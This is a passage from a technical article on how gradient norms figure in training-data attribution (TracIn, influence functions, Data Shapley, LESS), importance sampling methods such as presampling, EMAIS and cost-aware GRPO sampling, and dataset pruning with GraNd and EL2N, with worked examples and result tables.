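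The gradient norm can also underestimate influence. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites an argument by Hammoudeh and Lowd that common methods underrate some highly influential examples because confident predictions have small gradients. An example that the network learned from early in training may add almost nothing to the sum at later checkpoints. Garima and colleagues therefore recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

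If the test example is the training example itself, g′ = g and the score becomes

self-influence = Σ_k η_k ‖g(θ_k)‖²

Self-influence is a sum of squared gradient norms over one training run, weighted by the learning rate. GraNd instead averages the unsquared norm over several runs at one point in training. Self-influence cannot be negative, because a small gradient step on an example lowers that example's loss unless its gradient is zero. A mislabeled example therefore counts as a strong proponent of its own wrong label.

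Garima and colleagues used self-influence to search for wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that the network had rated most likely, retrained it and ranked the images by self-influence. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for two other methods, including influence functions. Since they used only the last layer, their score was essentially a sum of ‖δ‖²‖h‖² over checkpoints. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that gradient norms can find mislabeled images, although people usually cite it as evidence for TracIn.

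### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining the model, which TracIn does not. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this older statistical technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The technique starts from a fully trained model whose parameters minimise the average training loss, so the average gradient is zero.

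Give one example a small extra weight ε. This adds εg to the average gradient, so the parameters must move by some amount Δ to bring it back to zero. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, gives the change in the average gradient as HΔ. Hence

HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g

Removing one of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n. The test loss then rises by about

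(1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹g

A positive value means that the example was helping. Without H⁻¹, this would be a dot product of gradients like TracIn's.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test gradient is (1, 1). The two examples have equal gradient norms and equal dot products with the test gradient. But including H⁻¹ in the dot product gives 0.01 for the first example and 1 for the second. Changing the first parameter raises the loss on the other examples more, so removing the first example moves that parameter much less than removing the second example moves the second parameter.

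The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can change the sign of an example's estimated influence. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed each training image's influence on a test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values, and therefore the dot products between images, are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of the harmful images were 7s that looked very different from the test image.

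The norm still matters, since doubling g doubles the estimated influence. This is why examples with a high training loss have more influence in logistic regression, and Koh and Liang note that outliers can dominate the parameters.

For n examples and p parameters, calculating and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Even a network with 1.5 million parameters has a Hessian with more than two trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the full matrix. They approximate H⁻¹g′ once for each test example, using repeated Hessian-vector products, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient to get that example's score.

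Koh and Liang compared their influence estimates with the results of actual retraining for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. The two matched closely for logistic regression on ten digit classes. Deep networks violate the formula's assumptions because training often stops before a minimum and the loss surface may curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang still found the estimates useful on a convolutional network, but the derivation no longer guarantees their accuracy.

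### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out scores undervalue duplicates. If a classifier has an accuracy of 60% when trained with one or both of two identical images and 50% with neither, each image gets a score of zero, although removing both lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, address this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Data Shapley averages the gain from adding an example over all possible subsets of the other examples:

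φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here V(S) is the performance of a model trained on subset S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Equivalently, one can add the examples one at a time and average each one's gain in performance over all possible orders. With two copies of the same image, adding the first raises performance by 10 points and adding the second raises it by nothing, so each copy gets an average of 5.

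Ghorbani and Zou prove that, up to a constant factor, data Shapley is the only valuation rule that meets three conditions. An example that never changes performance gets a value of zero. Two examples that always make the same difference get the same value. If the performance measure is a sum of parts, such as the losses on separate test images, an example's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

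This definition treats the training method as a black box and does not use the gradient norm, but calculating the value exactly takes a number of training runs that grows exponentially with n. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples, retrain after adding each example, and stop going through an order once performance is close to that of the full dataset. With 1,000 examples, a single order can still take hundreds of training runs.

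A mislabeled example usually has a low or negative Shapley value and a high self-influence. Ghorbani and Zou searched for wrong labels in three datasets by inspecting the examples with the lowest Shapley values first. They found them faster than with leave-one-out scores, which did little better than random inspection on two of the three. Both Shapley value and self-influence can be used to find wrong labels, but keeping the highest-scoring examples would remove the errors if the score is Shapley value and retain them if it is self-influence.

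### Data Shapley within one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing the effect of each training step among the examples in its minibatch. They value each subset of the minibatch by how much the loss on a validation example would fall if only that subset contributed to the step. They use these values to calculate each example's Shapley value for the step, then add up its Shapley values over the run.

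To first order, each example's contribution is η g′ · g, whichever other examples are in the subset, so its Shapley value is the same number. The sum over steps is then the first-order TracIn score. (The paper's formulas have the opposite sign because they measure the change in loss, though its experiments count negative values as harmful.)

The second-order version adds the curvature of the validation loss, H′:

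value at one step = η g′ · g − (η²/2) gᵀH′G

where G is the sum of the batch's gradients. The correction comes from pairs of examples, and the Shapley rule divides each pair's joint effect equally between them. It also includes the example's own term, (η²/2) gᵀH′g, which grows with the square of the gradient norm. If the validation loss curves upwards along g, a longer gradient therefore helps less than proportionally and can eventually do harm by overshooting.

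For instance, suppose a model has one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1, a validation gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1. A training example with a gradient of 2 has a value of 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18 if it is alone in the batch. If the batch also contains a second copy, the correction doubles, so each copy has a value of 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. The correction doesn't directly account for copies in different batches.

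The method can compute the dot products from an ordinary backward pass if the validation example is in the same batch. For GPT-2, training while computing first-order values took about as long as normal training, and training while computing second-order values took about twice as long. The validation data must be available before training begins. The formulas also assume SGD, so Ding and colleagues developed a version for Adam.

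The table compares the methods with the gradient norm.

| Score | What it estimates | Cost | Role of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Upper limit on the effect at one step | One gradient per example, or less with a proxy | It is the score |
| TracIn | Drop in test loss over the steps that used the example | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Multiplies the cosine; squared in self-influence |
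| Influence function | Change in test loss after removal and retraining | An inverse-Hessian product per test example, plus training gradients | Scales the score, but curvature changes the ranking |
| Data Shapley | Average gain from adding the example to a subset | Many training runs | None |
| In-run Data Shapley | Share of the drop in validation loss during one run | One to two times normal training | Multiplies the cosine; squared in the second-order correction |

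### Why LESS uses cosine similarity

*LESS* adapts TracIn to choose instruction-tuning data for a particular task. It fine-tunes a language model on a random 5% of the candidates and saves four checkpoints. It then calculates the Adam update that each candidate would produce, compresses it to 8,192 numbers, and scores the candidate by how similar the result is to the average gradient of a few examples from the target task. It selects the highest-scoring 5% for training. For about 270,000 candidates, calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU.

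The comparison uses the cosine instead of the dot product, so the norm of a candidate's update has no effect. The dot product favours short answers, because they have larger gradients when the loss averages over tokens. The next table shows test scores for Llama-2-7B when the data is selected with and without the norm, and gives the average length of the selected data in brackets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, TydiQA of questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH of reasoning problems.

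| Target task | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Discarding the norm raised the scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points. Selection that included the norm did worse than random selection on two of the three tasks.

In LESS, which averages the loss over tokens, short answers have larger gradients than long ones. Long answers would tend to have the larger gradients if the loss summed over tokens instead. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) get the direction of this bias wrong in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, where they write that LESS uses the cosine to stop long answers from dominating.

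A weakness of the cosine is that it ignores how much the model still has to learn from an example. With two classes, the logit gradient always points along (1, −1) or (−1, 1), whether the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 or 0.999. In a linear model, an example at 0.5 and another at 0.999 could have the same cosine with a test gradient, even though the second would barely move the weights.

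### Form or content

Even with the cosine, the examples selected for MMLU averaged only 15 tokens. MMLU's answers are single letters, so the short length may reflect the form of the answers rather than the norm. The LESS paper argues that its selections match the reasoning a task requires and not just its surface form. In one example, the target is a Bengali question about when Bengal was divided. Selecting by word overlap retrieved Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS retrieved an English question about the year in which a quantum computer was shown to be feasible. But both answers are years, so the two questions share an answer format as well as a kind of reasoning.

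In September 2026, Kim and colleagues separated task from format by rewriting five benchmarks in seven answer formats each. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and program execution. The formats fell into three classes: true/false or yes/no, a choice of four options, and JSON, a structured data format. With the resulting 35 datasets, they could change either the task or the format while keeping the other the same.

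They calculated gradients on the answer tokens for 64 examples per dataset, leaving out the input and output embedding matrices so that shared vocabulary could not create similarity. They also corrected the cosine similarities for noise within each dataset. Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was about 0.4 for datasets with the same class of format but different tasks, and about zero for datasets with the same task but different classes of format, which was no higher than for pairs with nothing in common. The pattern held from early pretraining checkpoints to the final chat models.

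The data LESS selected showed the same preference. Answers consisting of a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU as among the candidates, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TydiQA. Kim and colleagues did not retrain any models, and they accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. Their result undermines the explanation for LESS's gains more than the gains themselves.

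Gradients can still reflect a shared topic in other settings. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts on the same topic as a training document but with different wording, and used them as validation examples for GPT-2. Among about 320,000 training texts, in-run Data Shapley ranked the original document around 142nd to 146th on average, while BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, ranked it about 20,900th. The loss in this experiment covered whole passages, whereas many of the answers that Kim and colleagues used were a single word or letter, which leaves less room for content to affect the gradient.

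### Whether influential examples have the expected properties

A harder test is to train models with and without certain data, then see whether attribution methods can find the data that made the difference. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this with GPT-2 models they trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences plausibly explained the difference.

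For grammar, removing the relevant training sentences had a clear effect in most cases. At 5.6 billion tokens, the full model scored 86% on sentences with words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). Without the relevant training sentences, the score fell to 54%, close to chance. Removing the sentences behind particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, so fewer facts were suitable for the test.

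The researchers compared three methods. GradSim uses plain gradient similarity, as TracIn does. TrackStar and K-FAC add different approximations of the inverse Hessian. All three scale gradients to the same length, so the norm doesn't affect their scores. To isolate the property, the researchers used each method to rank training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one.

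For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the target construction. The figure was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore", and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with the model trained on a general corpus and 26% with the one trained on Wikipedia. GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three, which suggests that the inverse Hessian adds useful information. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, probably because the correct and incorrect versions differ only in a word such as "himself". It matched the best attribution method on question word order and did worse on the rest.

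Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, may help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Another problem was that about 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which discards the norm and so gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They trained each model with only one random seed, so the exact percentages could differ in another run.

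### Retraining tests with a gradient-norm baseline

The most direct comparison would rank the same examples by gradient norm and by an attribution method, train one model on the top examples from each ranking, using the same number for both, and test the two models on the same task. The published tests each do part of this. Paul and colleagues retrained image classifiers on the examples with the highest GraNd scores, but compared the results with those from random subsets and two other difficulty scores, not with those from an attribution method. LESS compares the dot product with the cosine, which tests the effect of including the norm but not the norm alone.

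Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens and found that 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. After they removed these texts, a new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Influence functions gave a slightly smaller improvement. The same rule would not work with gradient norms, because they have no zero point that separates helpful from harmful texts. Removing the 16% of texts with the largest or smallest norms would still have been a useful control.

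Random selection is also an essential control, because choosing examples by accurate individual scores can still produce a poor set. Schoenegger and Roth tested how well a combination of gradients from a few selected examples could reconstruct the gradient of a test example. Common strategies, such as taking the highest-ranked examples, often did worse than random choice. This was partly because the highest-ranked examples tend to include outliers that influence many test examples, and partly because the selected examples are redundant with each other.

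Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, found the same problem after retraining. They wanted to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and selected training data from 5,000 GSM8K problems and 5,000 general instructions. The 1,000 examples with the highest LESS-style scores were all mathematics problems, yet a model trained on them scored 13 points below one trained on a random selection. Su and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of sources and prompt lengths. When they set quotas for both and used similar scores only to choose within each group, the model scored 12 points above random selection.

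## Sampling examples in proportion to gradient norm

Importance sampling aims to reduce noise in the minibatch gradient, which estimates the average gradient over the whole training set and varies with the examples drawn. It draws some examples more often than others but rescales their gradients so that the expected update stays the same, whereas training only on the highest-scoring examples changes what the model learns from. Drawing examples in proportion to their full gradient norms minimizes the variance of the minibatch gradient.

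### Why the gradient norm minimises noise

Suppose a training set has n examples and a step draws one of them, choosing example i with probability pᵢ. Multiply its gradient by the correction factor 1/(npᵢ). The expected result is

Σᵢ pᵢ · gᵢ/(npᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ

This is the average gradient ḡ, whatever the probabilities are, as long as no example with a nonzero gradient has a probability of zero. The variance, added up over all parameters, is the expected squared length of the corrected gradient minus the squared length of the average gradient:

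variance = (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²/pᵢ − ‖ḡ‖²

The probabilities appear only in the first term. Since they sum to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²/pᵢ = (Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²/pᵢ)(Σᵢ pᵢ) ≥ (Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖)²

The two sides are equal exactly when pᵢ is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖, so these probabilities give the lowest variance. Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015) proved this for gradients of any dimension in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, extending a classical result for scalars.

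Four examples with gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5 show what happens. The norms add up to 8.

| Gradient norm | Probability | Correction factor | Corrected norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.4 | 2 |

Every corrected gradient has the same length, the average of the original norms, so the only remaining noise comes from differences in direction. For norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the mean squared norm is (1 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 7 under uniform sampling and 2² = 4 under importance sampling.

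The relative drop in variance also depends on the gradients' directions, because ‖ḡ‖² is subtracted from both figures. If all four gradients point the same way, the variance falls from 3 to 0. If they are perpendicular, it falls from 5.25 to 2.25. A minibatch of b independent draws divides all these variances by b.

The total variance can fall while the noise in some parameters rises. In the perpendicular case, suppose each example affects a different parameter. The variance for the large example's parameter drops from 4.69 to 0.94, but for each of the other three it rises from 0.19 to 0.44, because their examples are now sampled half as often. Salaün, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, point out that each parameter would ideally have its own sampling probabilities, and they combine several sets of probabilities as a compromise.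 The problem is probably worse under Adam, which enlarges both the steps and the noise of parameters with small gradients.

### Sampling without the correction

The example with norm 5 is drawn 5/8 of the time, and the correction multiplies its gradient by 0.4, so its average weight is 5/8 × 0.4 = 1/4. Each of the other three also has an average weight of 1/8 × 2 = 1/4. Corrected sampling therefore doesn't change the implicit weights. The example with norm 5 still accounts for 5/8 of the summed expected norms, as it does under uniform sampling.

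Without the correction, the large example's norm counts twice, once in the length of its gradient and again in how often it is sampled. The expected norms become 1/8 for each small example and 25/8 for the large one, so the large example's share of the total rises from 5/8 to 25/28, or 89%. This has the same effect as multiplying each example's loss by an explicit weight proportional to its gradient norm. In the running example, B's logit gradient is three times as large as A's, so uncorrected sampling by logit gradient norm would make B's expected contribution at the logits nine times A's.

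A more extreme rule always takes the examples with the largest norms. If it took only the top one of the four examples, it would train on the same example at every step. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) uses such a rule as a baseline, calls it GradNorm, and credits it to Katharopoulos and Fleuret. But Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method draws examples at random and corrects for the probabilities, so a poor result for GradNorm would be weak evidence against their method. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), on fine-tuning language models, choosing the half of a batch with the largest gradients selected the noisiest examples.

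The correction preserves the expected gradient, and therefore the expected update under plain SGD. Adam and gradient clipping are nonlinear in the gradient, so with them a change in gradient noise can also change the average update.

### Out-of-date scores

Calculating every example's exact gradient norm before each step would take far more computation than the step itself. Alain and colleagues trained the network on one GPU while three others kept recalculating norms with Goodfellow's formula and sending one number per example to a shared database. The network had usually changed between the calculation of a norm and its use in training.

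Out-of-date scores don't bias the expected gradient, because the correction works for any probabilities, but they can add noise. Suppose the four norms change from 1, 1, 1 and 5 to 5, 1, 1 and 1, but the probabilities don't change. The first example now has a gradient norm of 5 and a correction factor of 2, so its corrected norm is 10 on the rare occasions when it is sampled. The mean squared norm is 13.6, compared with 7 for uniform sampling.

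Alain and colleagues limited this risk by adding a constant to every score. If the constant is 1, the scores become 2, 2, 2 and 6. The mean squared norm is 4.25 when the scores are current, compared with the optimum of 4, and 10.25 after the change.

Alain and colleagues tested the method on about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, with 50 runs for each of two settings. They used a fully connected network because Goodfellow's formula doesn't cover convolutional layers. Training loss fell faster than with ordinary SGD in both settings, but the final test errors were 7.56% for importance sampling and 7.54% for SGD. They suggest that the noise in ordinary SGD helped the network to generalise, in which case removing it would make generalisation worse.

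### Scoring a large batch to train on a small one

Katharopoulos and Fleuret avoid both the extra machines and the out-of-date scores. Their method, often called presampling, replaces the full gradient norm with the logit gradient norm, which tracked it closely in their tests. A step works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of B examples uniformly and run only the forward pass.
2. Calculate ‖δ‖ for each and divide by the total to get probabilities.
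3. Draw a small batch of b examples from the large one with these probabilities. The same example may come up more than once.
4. Multiply each drawn example's loss by 1/(B × its probability), and train on the small batch as usual.

The extra forward passes are worthwhile only if they remove enough noise. Katharopoulos and Fleuret measure the gain by a number τ, the factor by which one would have to enlarge a uniform batch to reduce the noise equally. Their formula compares the sampling probabilities with uniform ones, and simplifies to

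τ = mean of ‖δ‖² / (mean of ‖δ‖)²

If the four norms in the earlier example are logit gradient norms, τ is 7/4, or 1.75. This underestimates the reduction in variance because τ doesn't subtract ‖ḡ‖² from the numerator and denominator. In the perpendicular case, the variance falls by a factor of 5.25/2.25, or about 2.33.

They assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. An ordinary step on b examples then takes 3b units of time, and a presampled step takes B + 3b. With their image settings of B = 640 and b = 128, a presampled step takes 1,024 units instead of 384, so the method is sure to save time only when τ is above 2.67. The algorithm starts with uniform sampling, keeps a running average of τ with almost no extra computation, and switches to importance sampling once τ passes a threshold.

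A threshold of 2.67 is hard to reach. If a share q of the examples have equal, nonzero norms and the rest have norms of zero, τ is 1/q, so it reaches 2.67 only when the network has fully learned five eighths of the examples. Early in training, the norms are nearly equal and τ is close to 1, so scoring a large batch wastes time. Resampling also can't remove the noise from choosing the large batch, so with these batch sizes at least a fifth of the original variance remains.

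Katharopoulos and Fleuret set the threshold for images at 1.5. Because of an early error in the formula, the experiments compared the threshold with the square root of τ instead of τ itself, so sampling by gradient norm began only when τ reached 2.25. The next table gives test errors after equal training time, with uniform sampling as the baseline.

| Task | Uniform | Presampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 7.9% |
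| CIFAR-100 | 34% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on 67 kinds of indoor scene, half an hour | 33.7% | 28.1% |
| Handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, one hour | 11.4% | 10.6% |

Training loss improved more than test error, and was over ten times lower on CIFAR-10 and about three times lower on CIFAR-100. The largest gain in test error came from fine-tuning, where a pretrained network soon gets many examples right and τ can rise early. Sampling by loss instead of logit gradient norm helped on CIFAR-10, gave no speedup on CIFAR-100, and slowed training on the digits.

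### Running averages instead of extra forward passes

Kutsuna's method, EMAIS, removes the need for the large batch. It keeps a running average of each example's logit gradient norm and updates it only when the example appears in a minibatch, since the forward pass has already produced the logits. After two ordinary passes through the data to collect starting values, it samples examples according to these averages and corrects the losses for the uneven sampling.

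EMAIS uses three safeguards against bad scores. It averages over a longer history as training goes on, because short histories worked well early but, on one dataset, became unstable late in training. It also includes the running standard deviation of each example's norm in the score, so it samples an example with a fluctuating norm more often than it would using the average alone. If any example would appear more than once per minibatch on average, EMAIS takes the square root of all the sampling probabilities, rescales them to sum to one, and repeats this if necessary.

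Kutsuna estimates the variance under both uniform and importance sampling from the same minibatch. Their ratio gives the effective minibatch size:

N_eff = N × (uniform variance / importance-sampling variance)

In the perpendicular example, a minibatch of 128 would have an effective size of about 299. Less noise allows larger steps, so EMAIS multiplies the learning rate by N_eff/N for SGD and by the square root of that ratio for Adam. This changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the examples within it.

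Kutsuna tested the idea by recording N_eff during an EMAIS run on Fashion-MNIST, then training with uniformly sampled minibatches of those sizes and adjusting the learning rate in the same way. The two runs had nearly identical training loss and test error throughout. EMAIS therefore seems to work for the reason the theory gives, and its minibatches of 128 examples train the model about as well as larger uniform ones.

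He compared EMAIS with plain SGD, presampling and four other methods, using five runs for each setting. Two of those four appear in the table below, which shows test errors in per cent. RAIS, from 2018, predicts gradient norms with a regression model. The "confidence" method leaves out the correction and samples mainly by the average of 1 − p_y, which is half the L1 norm of the logit gradient. CINIC-10 has 90,000 small colour photographs for training. Settings 1 and 2 differ in weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

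| Dataset and training steps | Plain SGD | Presampling | Confidence | RAIS | EMAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 6,250 | 12.02 | 11.50 | 10.78 | 10.90 | 10.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 25,000 | 9.21 | 9.04 | 9.11 | 8.84 | 8.83 |
| CINIC-10, setting 1, 17,500 | 16.69 | 16.76 | 17.08 | 16.66 | 16.42 |
| CINIC-10, setting 1, 140,000 | 13.49 | 13.80 | 13.79 | 13.31 | 13.13 |
| CINIC-10, setting 2, 17,500 | 15.27 | 15.26 | 15.61 | 15.23 | 15.19 |
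| CINIC-10, setting 2, 140,000 | 12.67 | 16.82 | 13.03 | 12.75 | 12.70 |

Importance sampling helps most when there is too little time to train fully. On Fashion-MNIST, EMAIS's advantage over plain SGD shrank from 1.5 percentage points in the shortest run to 0.4 in the longest. On CINIC-10, the advantage stayed at about 0.3 to 0.4 points between the shortest and longest runs in setting 1, but disappeared in the longest run of setting 2, which gave the lowest errors of all. On chest X-rays, EMAIS beat SGD in mean average precision by 1.65 points after 35,000 steps and by 1.05 after 70,000.

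The uncorrected confidence method helped on Fashion-MNIST but did worse than plain SGD in all eight CINIC-10 comparisons. EMAIS beat the uncorrected method every time, although the correction is only one of several differences between the two.

Part of EMAIS's advantage comes from adjusting the learning rate. When Kutsuna switched off this adjustment, training loss and test error fell more slowly. Plain SGD used a fixed schedule, and he did not search for the best one, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

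EMAIS took about as long per step as plain SGD. Refreshing all the scores every 500 or 1,000 steps made little difference to training loss or test error, which suggests that out-of-date scores were not hurting its performance.

### Why presampling fails in some tests

Presampling's 16.82% error at the longest CINIC-10 training length is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.19 points. Presampling was also about three times slower per step than plain SGD on CINIC-10 and the X-rays, and six times slower on Fashion-MNIST. The table compares methods at equal numbers of steps, so presampling looks better there than it would at equal training time.

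Kutsuna wrote his own version, which drew each minibatch of 128 from a large batch of 1,024. That is a ratio of eight, while Katharopoulos and Fleuret recommend between two and six. The steady threefold slowdown also suggests that his version scored a large batch at most steps, instead of waiting until the gain justified the extra computation. These choices explain much of the slowdown but not the instability, since a larger batch should only reduce noise.

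Salaün, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization*, also got poor results from presampling. On CIFAR-100, it reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for uniform sampling after the same number of steps. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, presampling reached 26.3% and uniform sampling 47.4%. Their own method, which stores a logit gradient norm for each example much as EMAIS does, reached 74.3% on CIFAR-100 and 48.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

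Salaün and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to storing scores instead of resampling, but their own control experiment gives little support for this. When they put presampling's scores into their stored-score algorithm, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell further, to 43.6%, and on Tiny-ImageNet it stayed at about 26%, so the two methods' scores must have differed. They present the use of logits as a change from the 2018 method, but Katharopoulos and Fleuret had already defined their score at the outputs of the last layer before softmax, which are the logits. Differences in implementation probably account for much of the gap, so it is hard to say how well presampling works as originally described.

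### Language models and other recent tests

Stored scores are useful only if training returns to the same examples. Salaün and colleagues note that this requirement rules out their method for streamed data. It is also a serious obstacle in language-model pretraining, where a text may appear only once. Presampling doesn't need repeated examples, but it adds forward passes through a very large network. Pretraining minibatches can also contain millions of tokens, so there may be less to gain from reducing gradient noise.

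*Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026) scores noise levels instead of individual examples. Its models learn to restore corrupted sequences for logic and planning tasks, and each training step uses a noise level that sets how much corruption to apply. The method divides the noise levels into 32 bins, keeps a running estimate of the logit gradient norm in each, and samples more often from bins where the norm is large. With only 32 estimates to maintain, each is updated often, so the method doesn't need to see any sequence twice. This improved on the original sampling schedule in all the paper's experiments.

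Reinforcement learning suits importance sampling because the model writes its answers before the update, and their rewards already indicate which gradients will be large. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so the correct answer's multiplier is seven times as large in magnitude.

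Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, use the size of the advantage as a stand-in for the full gradient norm. They calculated exact norms for whole answers from models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and found correlations near 1 with the size of the advantage. They also take length into account, because a long answer costs more to train on. If answer i has norm Gᵢ and length cᵢ, counting the prompt, the total cost of reaching a given error is proportional to

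(Σᵢ Gᵢ²/pᵢ) × (Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total computation is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√cᵢ. If two answers have equal gradient norms but one is four times as long, the longer one should be sampled half as often. Mohri and colleagues correct for these probabilities, so the expected gradient stays the same.

They trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems and compared the best checkpoint from each run. The accuracies are averages over four benchmarks.

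| Model | GRPO | With cost-aware sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| 4 billion | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| 8 billion | 78.5% | 78.8% |

The larger benefit is in computation. On competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's best accuracy with 28% fewer training tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so with 51% fewer. The second figure is inflated because the baseline improved very slowly near the end of the 8-billion-parameter run. The saving was 17% in a comparison where the baseline only had to come close to the new method's peak. These figures count only the tokens in the gradient updates, not the computation used to generate the answers.

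Sampling by length alone did worse, so the gradient-norm estimate helps. However, some of the saving may come from skipping answers with no gradient. If all the answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. For a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. When Mohri and colleagues filtered out these zero-advantage prompts for both methods, cost-aware sampling scored 69.8%, slightly below the baseline's 70.6%. Mixing in 1% uniform sampling raised its score to 72.5%.

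The same principle can be used to choose how many answers to generate for each prompt. If prompt i's gradient has standard deviation σᵢ, *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives a total variance proportional to (Σσᵢ)² when the number of answers is proportional to σᵢ, and to NΣσᵢ² when all N prompts get the same number. For standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 5, these are 64 and 112, the same 4 to 7 ratio as in the sampling example.

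*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) connects importance sampling with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. It draws questions in proportion to this standard deviation and rescales the gradients, which gives each question an update in the same direction as GRPO's. GRPO's division would therefore exactly correct for the sampling if training drew questions this way. Ordinary GRPO draws them uniformly, so the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

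Comparisons between sampling methods depend on the training settings. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), earlier studies of prompt selection used a single learning rate and a fixed number of prompts per step, and changing either can change which method looks better. Less noisy gradients usually allow a higher learning rate, so a fair test would tune the rate separately for uniform and importance sampling.

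## Pruning a dataset by gradient norm

Unlike importance sampling, pruning deletes part of the training set before the main training run, and it doesn't correct for the missing examples. Paul and colleagues proposed GraNd and EL2N as scores for choosing which examples to delete. Their influence lemma implies that an example with a small gradient norm at a given training step can have little effect on any other example at that step, so removing it should do little harm.

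### The procedure

1. Train several networks on the whole dataset from different random initialisations, but only for a small part of the usual training time. Paul and colleagues trained ten networks, typically for 20 of the usual 200 epochs.
2. For every example, calculate either the full gradient norm (GraNd) or the L2 norm of the logit gradient (EL2N) in each network, and average over the networks.
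3. Sort the examples by this average and delete those with the lowest scores.
4. Train new networks on the remaining examples, again from random initialisations. Paul and colleagues used different seeds from those in step 1.

EL2N takes less compute than GraNd. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) explains that EL2N needs only the predictions that training already produces, while GraNd needs an extra forward and backward pass for each example. EL2N approximates GraNd only under certain conditions on the Jacobian, but Paul and colleagues found it to be the better score for pruning.

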